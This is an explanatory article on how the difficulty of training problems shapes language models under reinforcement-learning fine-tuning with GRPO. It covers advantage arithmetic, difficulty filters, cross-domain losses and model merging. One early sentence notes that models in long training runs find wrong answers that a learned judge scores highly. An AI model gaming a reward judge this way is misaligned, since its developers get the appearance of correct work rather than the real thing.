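# How the difficulty of training problems shapes language models in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

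## How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning works and what makes a problem hard

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but answers questions unreliably. Fine-tuning is any further training, on much less material, that adapts the base model to a purpose. For mathematics and programming, a common method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely.

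A model learns almost nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, so the useful ones lie somewhere in between. Researchers disagree about where. In some experiments the hardest problems available worked best, while in others problems from the middle of the range did. In several, training only on hard problems made the model lose skills it had before. Part of the disagreement arises because studies use "hard" and "better" to mean different things.

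### Rollouts, verifiers and rewards

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, sorts fine-tuning methods by who or what judges the answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked answers. Preference tuning uses a learned judge, often a second network trained on human comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, which replaced the learned judge with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

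*Tulu 3* applied RLVR at the end of a longer pipeline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied it directly to a base model without a supervised stage first. Accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because models in long training runs tend to find wrong answers that the judge scores highly.

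A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning and the final answer. A program called the verifier grades it. For mathematics, the verifier extracts the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the stored answer. For programming, it runs the code against test cases. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though DeepSeek added a second reward, with the same weight, for correct formatting. The verifier doesn't grade the reasoning, so a sound argument with a mistake in the last line earns 0, while a lucky guess earns 1.

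### One GRPO update

Most of the experiments on difficulty use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the average result.

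1. The trainer draws a batch of problems. DeepSeek-R1's training used 32 at each step.
2. The current model writes a group of G rollouts on each problem, with some randomness so that they differ. G was 64 in DeepSeekMath's training and 16 in DeepSeek-R1's.
3. The verifier gives every rollout a reward.
4. The trainer computes an advantage for each rollout: the number, positive or negative, that sets how strongly the update will reinforce or discourage it.
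5. The optimizer changes the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less so. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model.
6. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts.

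The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one is correct. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. If seven attempts are correct instead, each correct one gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

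| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Relative size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The exact values depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for group-based advantages in general. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation would give +2.47 and −0.35 in the one-in-eight case, but the pattern is the same.

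The last column comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They added up the pushes from all the rollouts in a group and proved that, for 0/1 rewards, the total equals the group's standard deviation times a direction, which runs from the average wrong rollout towards the average correct one. If k of G rollouts are correct, the multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G. It is largest for an even split and zero when all the rollouts agree. (The proof covers the first step after sampling and leaves clipping and the drift penalty aside.)

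### Why the middle carries most signal

A group in which every rollout succeeds, or every rollout fails, is a zero-variance group. All its rewards equal the mean, so GRPO has nothing to compare and learns nothing from them. How often this happens depends on the pass rate p, the share of the model's rollouts on a problem that are correct. Eight independent attempts all succeed with probability p⁸ and all fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the chance of a mixed group is

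1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance of a mixed group is about 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.57 at p = 0.1, and 0.08 at p = 0.01. A problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as unlikely to produce a mixed group as one that it solves 1% of the time. With 64 rollouts, the chance at p = 0.01 rises to about 0.47, but a problem with a pass rate of exactly zero never produces a mixed group, whatever the group size.

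Hard problems therefore produce fewer mixed groups, and the mixed groups they do produce tend to be lopsided, which makes the update smaller. With groups of eight, Bay and Yearick's formula gives an average update at a 5% pass rate that is about a quarter the size of the one at 50%. They also applied the arithmetic to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with pass rates measured from 64 attempts each by Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of these problems would give no signal on a typical draw.

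All of this concerns how far the weights move. Bay and Yearick leave open whether the movement improves the model on other problems.

### Lucky answers

When only one of eight rollouts is correct, GRPO can strongly reinforce a lucky guess, because the verifier accepts a correct answer however the model reached it. The lone correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for a correct rollout in an evenly split group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem that called for an argument from parallel lines and a right angle. The model wrote 40 with no argument, and 40 was correct. If the other seven rollouts in the group failed, GRPO would reinforce every token of that answer, and the model would become more likely to skip the reasoning on other problems. GRPO would also make the seven failed attempts slightly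 less likely, though some might be sound for most of their length.

Researchers disagree about whether to curb this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces it to the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The paper calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The lone success then gets 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group, a ratio of 1.75 instead of 2.65. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this change gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, and that those answers may be valuable. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the mean pass rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. However, each simulated problem was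 a single adjustable number, so the simulation could not capture the effects of lucky answers or of habits spreading from one problem to another.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Dr. GRPO and deliberately amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers. Which design is right depends on how often those answers rest on correct reasoning. If they usually do, the large advantage is a good way to teach the model something new, but if they seldom do, it teaches the model to guess.

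### Dropping the groups that teach nothing

Since zero-variance groups contribute nothing, many trainers discard them and sample replacements. A team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced this method, called dynamic sampling, in *DAPO* (2025). They had noticed that as training went on, the model solved a growing number of problems on every attempt, which left fewer useful problems in each batch and made the updates noisier. Their system keeps drawing problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step raised the score on the 2024 AIME competition from 42 to 50. It was the last of several changes made cumulatively, so the gain may partly depend on the earlier ones.

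Dynamic sampling does not always improve accuracy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested it with groups of eight and found that it increased the quantity the optimizer maximizes and the amount of computation, but not accuracy. The paper suggests that the method may discard correct responses and leave inferior ones to learn from. That is hard to reconcile with the original rule, which keeps or drops all the rollouts on a problem together. The method can, however, require much more computation. At a pass rate of 1%, a trainer using groups of eight needs about 13 groups, or roughly 100 rollouts, to get one group with both correct and incorrect responses.

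Dynamic sampling also filters problems by difficulty, even when this isn't intended. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when every problem gets the same group size, hard problems mostly produce all-wrong groups, which the trainer discards, so training drifts towards a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems. A study can therefore train on "hard data" and still get most of its updates from the easier problems in that data.

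### The reward-variance argument

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more theoretical case for the middle. Take training that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, where the penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the initial one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. The ideal solution to this problem has a simple form. Start from the initial model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(1/β) if the answer is correct, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For a problem with pass rate p, the divergence between the initial model and this ideal is

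D = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

When 1/β is small, D is approximately p(1 − p)/(2β²). The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a 0/1 reward. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at p = 0.5, so the ideal model differs most from the current one on problems of middle difficulty. Bae and colleagues use that difference to measure how much there is to learn.

The argument assumes 0/1 rewards, a training target equal to the ideal solution of the penalized problem, and 1/β much smaller than 1 (a very heavy penalty). It also drops the higher-order terms of the expansion. The result is therefore an approximation of D, although Bae and colleagues present it as a lower bound. At p = 0.5, the exact D is slightly smaller than the stated bound for every finite β.

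The assumption of a heavy penalty is the bigger worry. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, and *DAPO* removed the penalty altogether. When β is that small, the exact formula peaks at a pass rate close to β, about 4% for β = 0.04, instead of in the middle. This doesn't establish that very hard problems are best for training, because D measures only the distance to the end point of training, and a model must first happen to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one. The arithmetic of mixed groups is a stronger reason to expect the most signal at intermediate pass rates.

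Bae and colleagues also tested the idea by training a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B with 16 rollouts per problem, keeping only problems whose current pass rate fell within a chosen band. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 26.3% with no filter, 27.3% when they dropped only problems whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and 30.1% when they kept pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7. With a 7B model, accuracy was 41.8% with the narrow band and 39.6% with no filter.

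In the 3B results, dropping only the all-wrong groups gave 24.9%, and dropping only the all-correct groups gave 24.2%. Both are worse than no filter, although in theory neither kind of group should have any effect. Either the averages are noisy by a couple of points, or the extra rewards for format and language in this experiment made these groups somewhat useful. The gain of nearly four points from the narrow band is easier to trust than the one-point differences around it.

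### Three ways to say that a problem is hard

The oldest measure of difficulty is a grade assigned by people. MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, grades each problem from 1 to 5. These grades stay fixed and can be reused without extra work, and on average models do worse on problems with higher grades. In tests by Bae and colleagues, the model trained without a filter solved 88% of level 1 problems and 31% of level 5 problems. Since it solved nearly a third of the problems at the hardest level, a label of 5 is only a rough guide to the pass rate on any particular problem.

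Most recent studies instead measure the pass rate of a reference model once, before training starts. The reference model varies between studies. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, used the model they were about to train, with five or ten attempts per problem. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) used 64 attempts by a model that had already been through reinforcement learning on the same problems, so the problems it counts as hard are those that remain hard after training. *Learning from Less* (2026) took one attempt from each of ten models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives every language model an ability score and every problem a difficulty score. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two scores.

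A pass rate from a few attempts is a rough estimate. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) warns that a problem can cross a difficulty threshold from one measurement to the next even if the model hasn't changed. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five attempts in a row, which would make the problem look like one it can never solve. Measured difficulty also depends on the model as well as the problem. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), swapping one model for another moved 32.3% of problems to a different category (never, sometimes or always solved).

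The remaining option is to measure the current model's pass rate repeatedly during training, as Bae and colleagues' filter does. The problems it selected had an average pass rate of about one half for the model in training throughout the run. When the team tested the initial and finished models on the same batches, both models' pass rates fell steadily from the earlier batches to the later ones. Studies that recommend "medium" problems based on the current model's pass rate may therefore be recommending many of the same problems as studies that recommend "hard" ones based on the initial model's.

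The cut-off for "hard" also differs between papers. Pikus and colleagues call the lowest-ranked tenth of their data hard, regardless of its pass rates. With a capable model and an easy dataset, that tenth may consist mostly of problems the model sometimes solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* calls problems hard if the initial model failed all eight attempts at them.

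### Pass@k and the common tests

Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. For a single problem with pass rate p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem with a pass rate of 1% has a pass@100 of about 63%. To estimate it, researchers usually generate n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

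pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 77%. The two numbers can part company. Training can raise pass@1 merely by making the model reliable on problems that it already solved sometimes, and pass@k at a large k then hardly moves. A fall in pass@k means that some problems have slipped further out of reach.

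Four tests come up repeatedly in the experiments on difficulty:

- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, with 7,473 of them for training.
- **MATH** holds some 12,000 high-school competition problems, and many studies test on a sample of 500 called MATH500.
- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder competition with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
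- **HumanEval** asks for short Python functions and checks them by running unit tests.

### Better at what, and compared with what?

The claim that hard problems make a better model is incomplete unless it specifies how the model is tested and what the hard problems are compared with. Hard-only training, meaning training restricted to problems with a low pass rate or a high difficulty label, may raise the score on a target benchmark, the test that the training is meant to improve, such as AIME. General reasoning, taken here as performance on easier problems, other subjects and other kinds of task, may also rise, stay the same or fall. Hard problems might work better than an equal number of easy ones but worse than medium ones, a random sample or the whole dataset. Where accuracy follows an inverse-U pattern, first rising and then falling as the training problems get harder, a study that compares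 only the easiest and hardest problems will miss the peak.

A hard test does not always require hard training problems. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained a small Qwen mathematics model on each of several question sets and evaluated it on five tests, including AIME. When the prompts used the model's usual format, training on GSM8K gave the best final average and nearly doubled accuracy, even though GSM8K is far easier than any of the five tests. The paper proposes that the model could already do the mathematics and that easy questions were enough to bring out this ability. With an unfamiliar prompt format, accuracy levelled off lower after training on narrow question sets, and broad coverage mattered more.

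## Harder maths data: gains in competition maths, losses in simple programming

Removing the easier problems from a mathematics training set can raise a model's competition maths scores but lower its score on simple programming tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* while building GURU, a set of about 92,000 training problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, once on all their mathematics problems and once on a harder subset. Each run lasted 200 GRPO steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem.

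### How the filter picked the harder problems

The filter relied on the pass rates of two reference models, each measured from 16 attempts per problem. The weaker was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of the model in training, and the stronger was the larger Qwen3-30B. The team dropped a mathematics problem if any of the following held:

- The weaker model solved it at least 15 times, so it had little left to teach.
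- The stronger model never solved it, which often points to an ambiguous question or a wrong stored answer.
- The weaker model solved it more often than the stronger one. The team suspects that in such cases the stored answer is wrong and the weaker model memorized it during earlier training.
- The stronger model solved it at least 12 times and was ahead of the weaker one by no more than 6.

The last rule applied only to mathematics, where problems were plentiful. Together the four rules cut the set from 118,200 problems to 54,400.

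These rules remove every problem that the weaker model solved more than 11 times out of 16, so the subset is harder on average. But they don't select strictly by difficulty. They drop a problem that the weaker model solved 6 times and the stronger one 12 times, but keep a problem that both solved 11 times. They also remove the hardest problems, which the stronger model never solved. "Hard" here means roughly the middle and upper part of the difficulty range, without the easiest or hardest problems.

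### What changed

Besides MATH500, AIME and HumanEval, the team used four other tests. AMC is the set of qualifying competitions for AIME, and LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests. HiTab and MultiHiertt ask questions about tables, and those in MultiHiertt often require several tables. The last column below shows each change as a number of answers.

| Test | All problems | Harder subset | Change | In answers |
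|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 | 14 of 500 |
| AMC | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 | 21 of 332 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 | 14 of 240 (30 problems, 8 attempts each) |
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 | 15 of 164 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 | 1 of 279 |
| HiTab | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 | 6 of 200 |
| MultiHiertt | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 | 7 of 200 |

In the harder run, accuracy also collapsed on HumanEval after about 100 steps and on HiTab after about 150. The table doesn't show this because it reports the best accuracy reached within the 200 steps. The 9.2-point gap therefore compares peak accuracies, and a developer who kept the final model from the harder run would have got lower accuracy than the table reports.

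Cheng and colleagues conclude that harder data helps within its own subject but risks worsening performance on easier tasks in other subjects, though not on harder ones. They consider aggressive filtering reasonable for a developer who cares only about difficult tests in one subject. For anyone who wants a broader model, they suggest a more balanced range of difficulties or training data from the other subjects.

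### How much of the difference is noise

HumanEval has 164 tasks, and each model had one attempt at each. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164), or about 3 points. If the two scores in the table are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.6 points. The 9.2-point loss is two standard errors, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to about 18 points. Both models faced the same tasks, which probably narrows the interval. For example, if the model trained on harder data failed 25 tasks that the other solved, and solved 10 that the other failed, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

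The AIME result is less certain because the test has only 30 problems, although making eight attempts at each reduces the effect of luck on individual attempts. A single score could have a standard error of up to 7 points as an estimate of how a model would do on similar competitions. The 5.9-point gain amounts to 14 more correct attempts, which could come entirely from two problems that went from never solved to solved seven times out of eight. MATH500 and AMC scores moved in the same direction, which makes a real improvement in mathematics more believable than the AIME figure does alone.

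The changes on HiTab, MultiHiertt and LiveCodeBench are each smaller than one standard error. This weakens the claim that easy tasks suffer and hard ones don't, which rests almost entirely on HumanEval. LiveCodeBench is also weak evidence that hard tasks are spared. The harder run lost 15 of the 135 HumanEval tasks that the other run solved, or 11%. An 11% loss on LiveCodeBench would be about 3 of 31 problems, too few to distinguish from a loss of one.

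Training also adds randomness, and this experiment had only one run per condition. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models on data drawn mostly from GURU, with three random seeds for each method. The standard deviation of the HumanEval scores across seeds ranged from 0.3 to 3.7 points, depending on the model and the method. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs would therefore be roughly 0.4 to 5 points. A loss of 9.2 points is at the edge of what noise could produce, and the later collapse on the same test makes a real effect even more likely, though its size remains very uncertain.

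### Cleaner data and more signal per step

Even if both effects are real, difficulty may not be the cause, because the subset differed from the full set in other ways. Two of the four rules remove problems whose stored answers may be wrong. GRPO reinforces wrong solutions when the stored answer is wrong, so removing these problems could raise mathematics scores even if the average difficulty stayed the same.

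The filter also removed many easy and impossible problems that would have produced zero-variance groups. The weights therefore probably moved further in the same 200 steps, and the team used no drift penalty to limit this. The harder run also repeated problems. At 512 problems a step, 200 steps use 102,400 problems, which is nearly two passes through the subset but less than one through the full set.

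So the loss on HumanEval could result from *more* mathematics training, with the difficulty of the problems contributing only indirectly. A third run that removed only the suspect labels would have separated the effect of label quality from that of difficulty. Comparing the two runs at the same mathematics score would have helped to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the amount of learning.

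### Mathematics training moves coding scores without any difficulty filter

Other experiments show that mathematics training can change programming scores by far more than 9 points even when the problems are not selected for difficulty. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-7B-Base on random samples of 10,000 problems, one from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems that also went into GURU, and one from CountDown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They tested the resulting models on HumanEval, on MBPP (another set of short Python tasks) and on two kinds of logic puzzle.

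| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP | Logic puzzles (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 82.0 | 39.2 | 24.1 |
| CountDown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.1 |
| Both | 66.5 | 62.0 | 22.4 |

Competition problems raised HumanEval by 12 points, while the arithmetic game lowered it by 46. That is a much larger effect than the one in the GURU experiment, and it came from a change in the type of mathematics. The first row matters too. If Qwen2.5-7B-Base starts at about 70% on HumanEval, the harder GURU run, at 73.1%, need not have made the model worse at programming than it was at the outset. It may only have missed an improvement that the full set delivered. (The two teams used different prompts and settings, so the comparison is loose.)

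The GURU paper contains a similar warning. The team tested two models that other groups had trained from the same 7B base, mostly on mathematics. Under identical test conditions, the two models scored 67.4% and 58.1% on HumanEval, a gap of about 9 points. GURU-7B, which the team trained on all six subjects, scored 82.6%.

Training on mathematics can also lower science scores. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems per subject, choosing mathematics problems that suited the model's ability. After science training, the model scored 38.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Further training on mathematics lowered the score to 25.4%, about the level of guessing among four options, while further training on logic or puzzles instead lowered it by less than a point. When mathematics came before science, the model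 scored 40.8%, so the mathematics did no harm in that order. Mixing mathematics, science and logic in one run gave 40.0% on science and the best average of the seven schedules tested on those three subjects.

The starting model also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from GURU's, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. A loss in one model after mathematics training is therefore weak evidence about what another model would lose, whatever the difficulty of the problems.

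### Reasoning, format or stability

A model's HumanEval score can fall even if the model reasons about programs as well as before. After much practice at putting final answers in a box, it might still be able to write the function but present the code in a form that the test program can't find and run.

Several of Li and colleagues' results are hard to explain except by changes in how the models formatted their answers. HumanEval and MBPP are similar tests, yet after training on DeepScaleR the first rose by 12 points and the second fell by 26. A general change in programming ability would move both in the same direction. On one of the two logic puzzle tests, training on programming alone raised the score from the base model's 0.3% to 31.2%, which suggests that the base model had mostly been failing to format its answers as required. When the team read the programming-trained model's answers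 to questions from other subjects, they found inconsistent formats that prevented the grader from extracting the answer.

They also tested a single model, trained on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with three prompt templates (the standard wording placed around each question). Its MBPP score was 3.0% with one template, 51.8% with another and 64.4% with the third. On HumanEval, changing the template made a difference of only about 3 points. Format effects can therefore be much larger than the GURU result, but they differ so much between tests that their size on one can't be inferred from their size on another.

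The GURU team used the same system prompt in both runs, and the reward did not depend on special tokens in the prompt. These precautions keep the two runs comparable, but one could still drift further than the other from the format that HumanEval expects. Sorting the failed programs into those the grader couldn't extract and those that ran and gave wrong results would largely settle whether format drift explains the losses.

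The sudden drops at 100 and 150 steps suggest that instability also played a part. Li and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on grid-filling puzzles. With a reward of 1 for a perfect grid and 0 otherwise, the model almost never received any reward, and training collapsed. Its performance in other subjects also suffered, with MATH500 falling from 56.4% to 41.8% and both programming scores dropping sharply. When the team instead rewarded the fraction of cells filled in correctly, training on the same puzzles raised MATH500 to 69.0%. Theeariler damage therefore came from combining hard problems with a reward the model could hardly ever obtain.

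The GURU run's mathematics scores rose, so it was not in that state. But its reward was also all-or-nothing, and the filter kept problems that the weaker model had failed 16 times in a row, so a milder version of it is plausible. Instability would explain the late collapses better than the lower peak. A drift in format or a larger dose of mathematics seems at least as likely to explain the lower peak as a loss of reasoning. Forgetting due to a lack of easy problems could also explain it.

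### One specialist per subject

One way to protect other subjects during mathematics training is to include them in the training data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding programming problems to the two mathematics sets raised the HumanEval score from 66.5% to 82.3% and left the mathematics average almost unchanged. Adding puzzles instead lowered the HumanEval score to 25.0%, so more varied training is not enough unless it includes the subject at risk.

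Another remedy, common by 2026, is to train a separate specialist model for each subject and then combine the specialists. Each specialist can train on the difficulty that suits its subject. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, did this with two of Alibaba's instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B. They trained specialists in mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and software tool use. For mathematics, they removed every problem that a 7B reference model had solved more than 4 times out of 8, which left 38,131 problems. For science, the cut-off was 6 out of 8 and the reference model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They did not filter the other three subjects by difficulty.

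The mathematics specialists show no sign of the loss seen with GURU. The 4B specialist improved from 53.1% to 58.4% on AIME 2026 and from 57.2% to 61.8% on GPQA, and gained about a point on two versions of LiveCodeBench. The 8B specialist improved from 14.6% to 39.9% on AIME 2026 and stayed level on LiveCodeBench. These scores are much steadier than GURU's because each question was attempted 32 times.

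This result agrees with other studies in which hard data did no harm in other domains, but it doesn't contradict the GURU experiment. LiveCodeBench scores hardly changed in GURU either, and Wu and colleagues did not use HumanEval or any other test of simple programming. Their models had also been instruction-tuned, which probably made their answer formats more robust. In Li and colleagues' study, CountDown training lowered the base model's HumanEval score by 46 points but the instruction-tuned version's by only 3. Wu and colleagues also didn't train a maths specialist with the easy problems left in, so we can't tell from their results whether removing those problems helped.

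### Merging compared with joint training

Merging works directly on the weights. For each specialist, the team subtracted the starting model's weights from the specialist's to get the change that training had made. They then added the five changes together, scaled them down, and applied them to the starting model:

merged weights = starting weights + 0.6 × (sum of the five changes)

The 4B model's average score was 63.7% with a factor of 0.6, but 58.7% with a factor of 0.2, which is the same as taking the plain average of the five changes. Larger factors made the 8B model's answers much longer, partly because the model used a longer style of reasoning that its prompt was meant to switch off.

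The team compared merging with two alternatives, joint training and distillation. Joint training was a single GRPO run on a mixture of all five subjects. The mixture was 25% mathematics, and its proportions came from an earlier comparison, *To Mix or To Merge* (2026). In distillation, a new model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigned to each token. The averages below cover eight tests. IFBench measures how well a model follows explicit instructions about its answer.

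| Method | Average, 4B | Average, 8B | AIME 2026, 4B | AIME 2026, 8B | IFBench, 4B | IFBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 42.0 | 53.1 | 14.6 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
| Five specialists, each on its own subject | 63.9 | 53.8 | 58.4 | 39.9 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Merged | 63.7 | 53.7 | 61.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Joint training | 62.3 | 54.6 | 59.0 | 47.2 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Distilled | 63.3 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 42.8 |

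On average, merging and joint training performed similarly. Merging scored 1.4 points higher with the 4B model and 0.9 points lower with the 8B model. In mathematics, both usually beat the mathematics specialist, because training in science and programming helped too. Training in the other subjects did not improve instruction following, where the merged models kept only about 60% of the specialist's improvement. Distillation preserved much more of that improvement, but the distilled models rarely surpassed the specialists they copied.

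The five changes interfered little with each other. Wu's team measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of changes in a middle layer of the network, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For mathematics and science the cosine was 0.02 in the 4B model and 0.05 in the 8B model. For every pair involving instructions or tools it was within 0.0023 of zero. Changes at right angles can add up without cancelling, which fits the absence of large losses. No combined 4B model scored below the starting model on recalling facts or reasoning over long documents, two kinds of task that none of the training covered.

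Joint training required the least processor time to produce a single model from scratch. For the 4B model, it took 3,042 hours, compared with 5,220 hours to train the five specialists and only minutes more to merge them. Joint training used the same filtered mathematics and science problems as the specialists, so its results are relevant to how to combine subjects but don't test the effect of difficulty.

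## Training on the hardest tenth of grade-school maths problems

If a developer can train on only a tenth of the available problems, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* recommends the hardest tenth. Pikus and colleagues found that training on the hardest tenth of GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 39.4 percentage points, compared with 34.9 for a random tenth and 8.3 for the easiest tenth. Choosing the hardest problems was therefore much better than choosing the easiest, but only slightly better than choosing at random.

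### Four ways to choose a tenth

The main experiments used three instruction-tuned models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters. A further test used Meta's weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team trained models on GSM8K and on Tracking Shuffled Objects, a task in which the model reads a series of swaps among seven objects and works out where each one ends up. The second task has only 250 problems, half of which went into the test set.

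For each model, the team first measured the pass rate on every training problem, using five attempts per problem on GSM8K and ten on object tracking. They then formed four subsets: the problems with the lowest pass rates, those with the highest, those nearest the median, and a random sample. Each subset held 10% of the training problems, about 747 for GSM8K and 12 for object tracking.

Every run lasted 1,000 steps with groups of eight rollouts. One version of the paper gives a batch size of 32 problems per update. Another gives a batch size of one, because of limited memory, and adds that the models' weights were compressed to four bits each. With one problem per update, a GSM8K run would go through its subset about 1.3 times, and an object-tracking run would go through its subset about 83 times.

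Computing a pass rate requires the correct answer, so finding the hardest tenth of GSM8K this way requires answers to all 7,473 problems. The method therefore doesn't save annotation, although Pikus and colleagues present it as a way to make the most of an annotation budget. It may not save computation either, since five attempts at every problem come to about 37,000 rollouts, whereas a training run with one problem per update needs only 8,000.

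### The gains

The table shows how many percentage points each model gained over its own starting accuracy.

| Task | Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
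| Object tracking | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Object tracking | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

The hardest subset gave the best result in every row. The largest gain in this comparison is 40.3 points, although the abstract reports gains of up to 47%. On GSM8K, the hardest subset beat the random subset by nearly 5 points for the two Qwen models and by about 1 point for Phi-4 and Llama. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of a difference between two trained models is a little over 1 point. Only the Qwen leads are larger than this sampling noise. The paper gives one result per condition, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

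Object tracking is a much noisier test. It has 125 test problems, so each is worth 0.8 points, and the four Phi-4 results differ by at most five problems. The Qwen models show larger gaps, but each subset contained only a dozen problems, so another dozen of the same difficulty might have given a different result.

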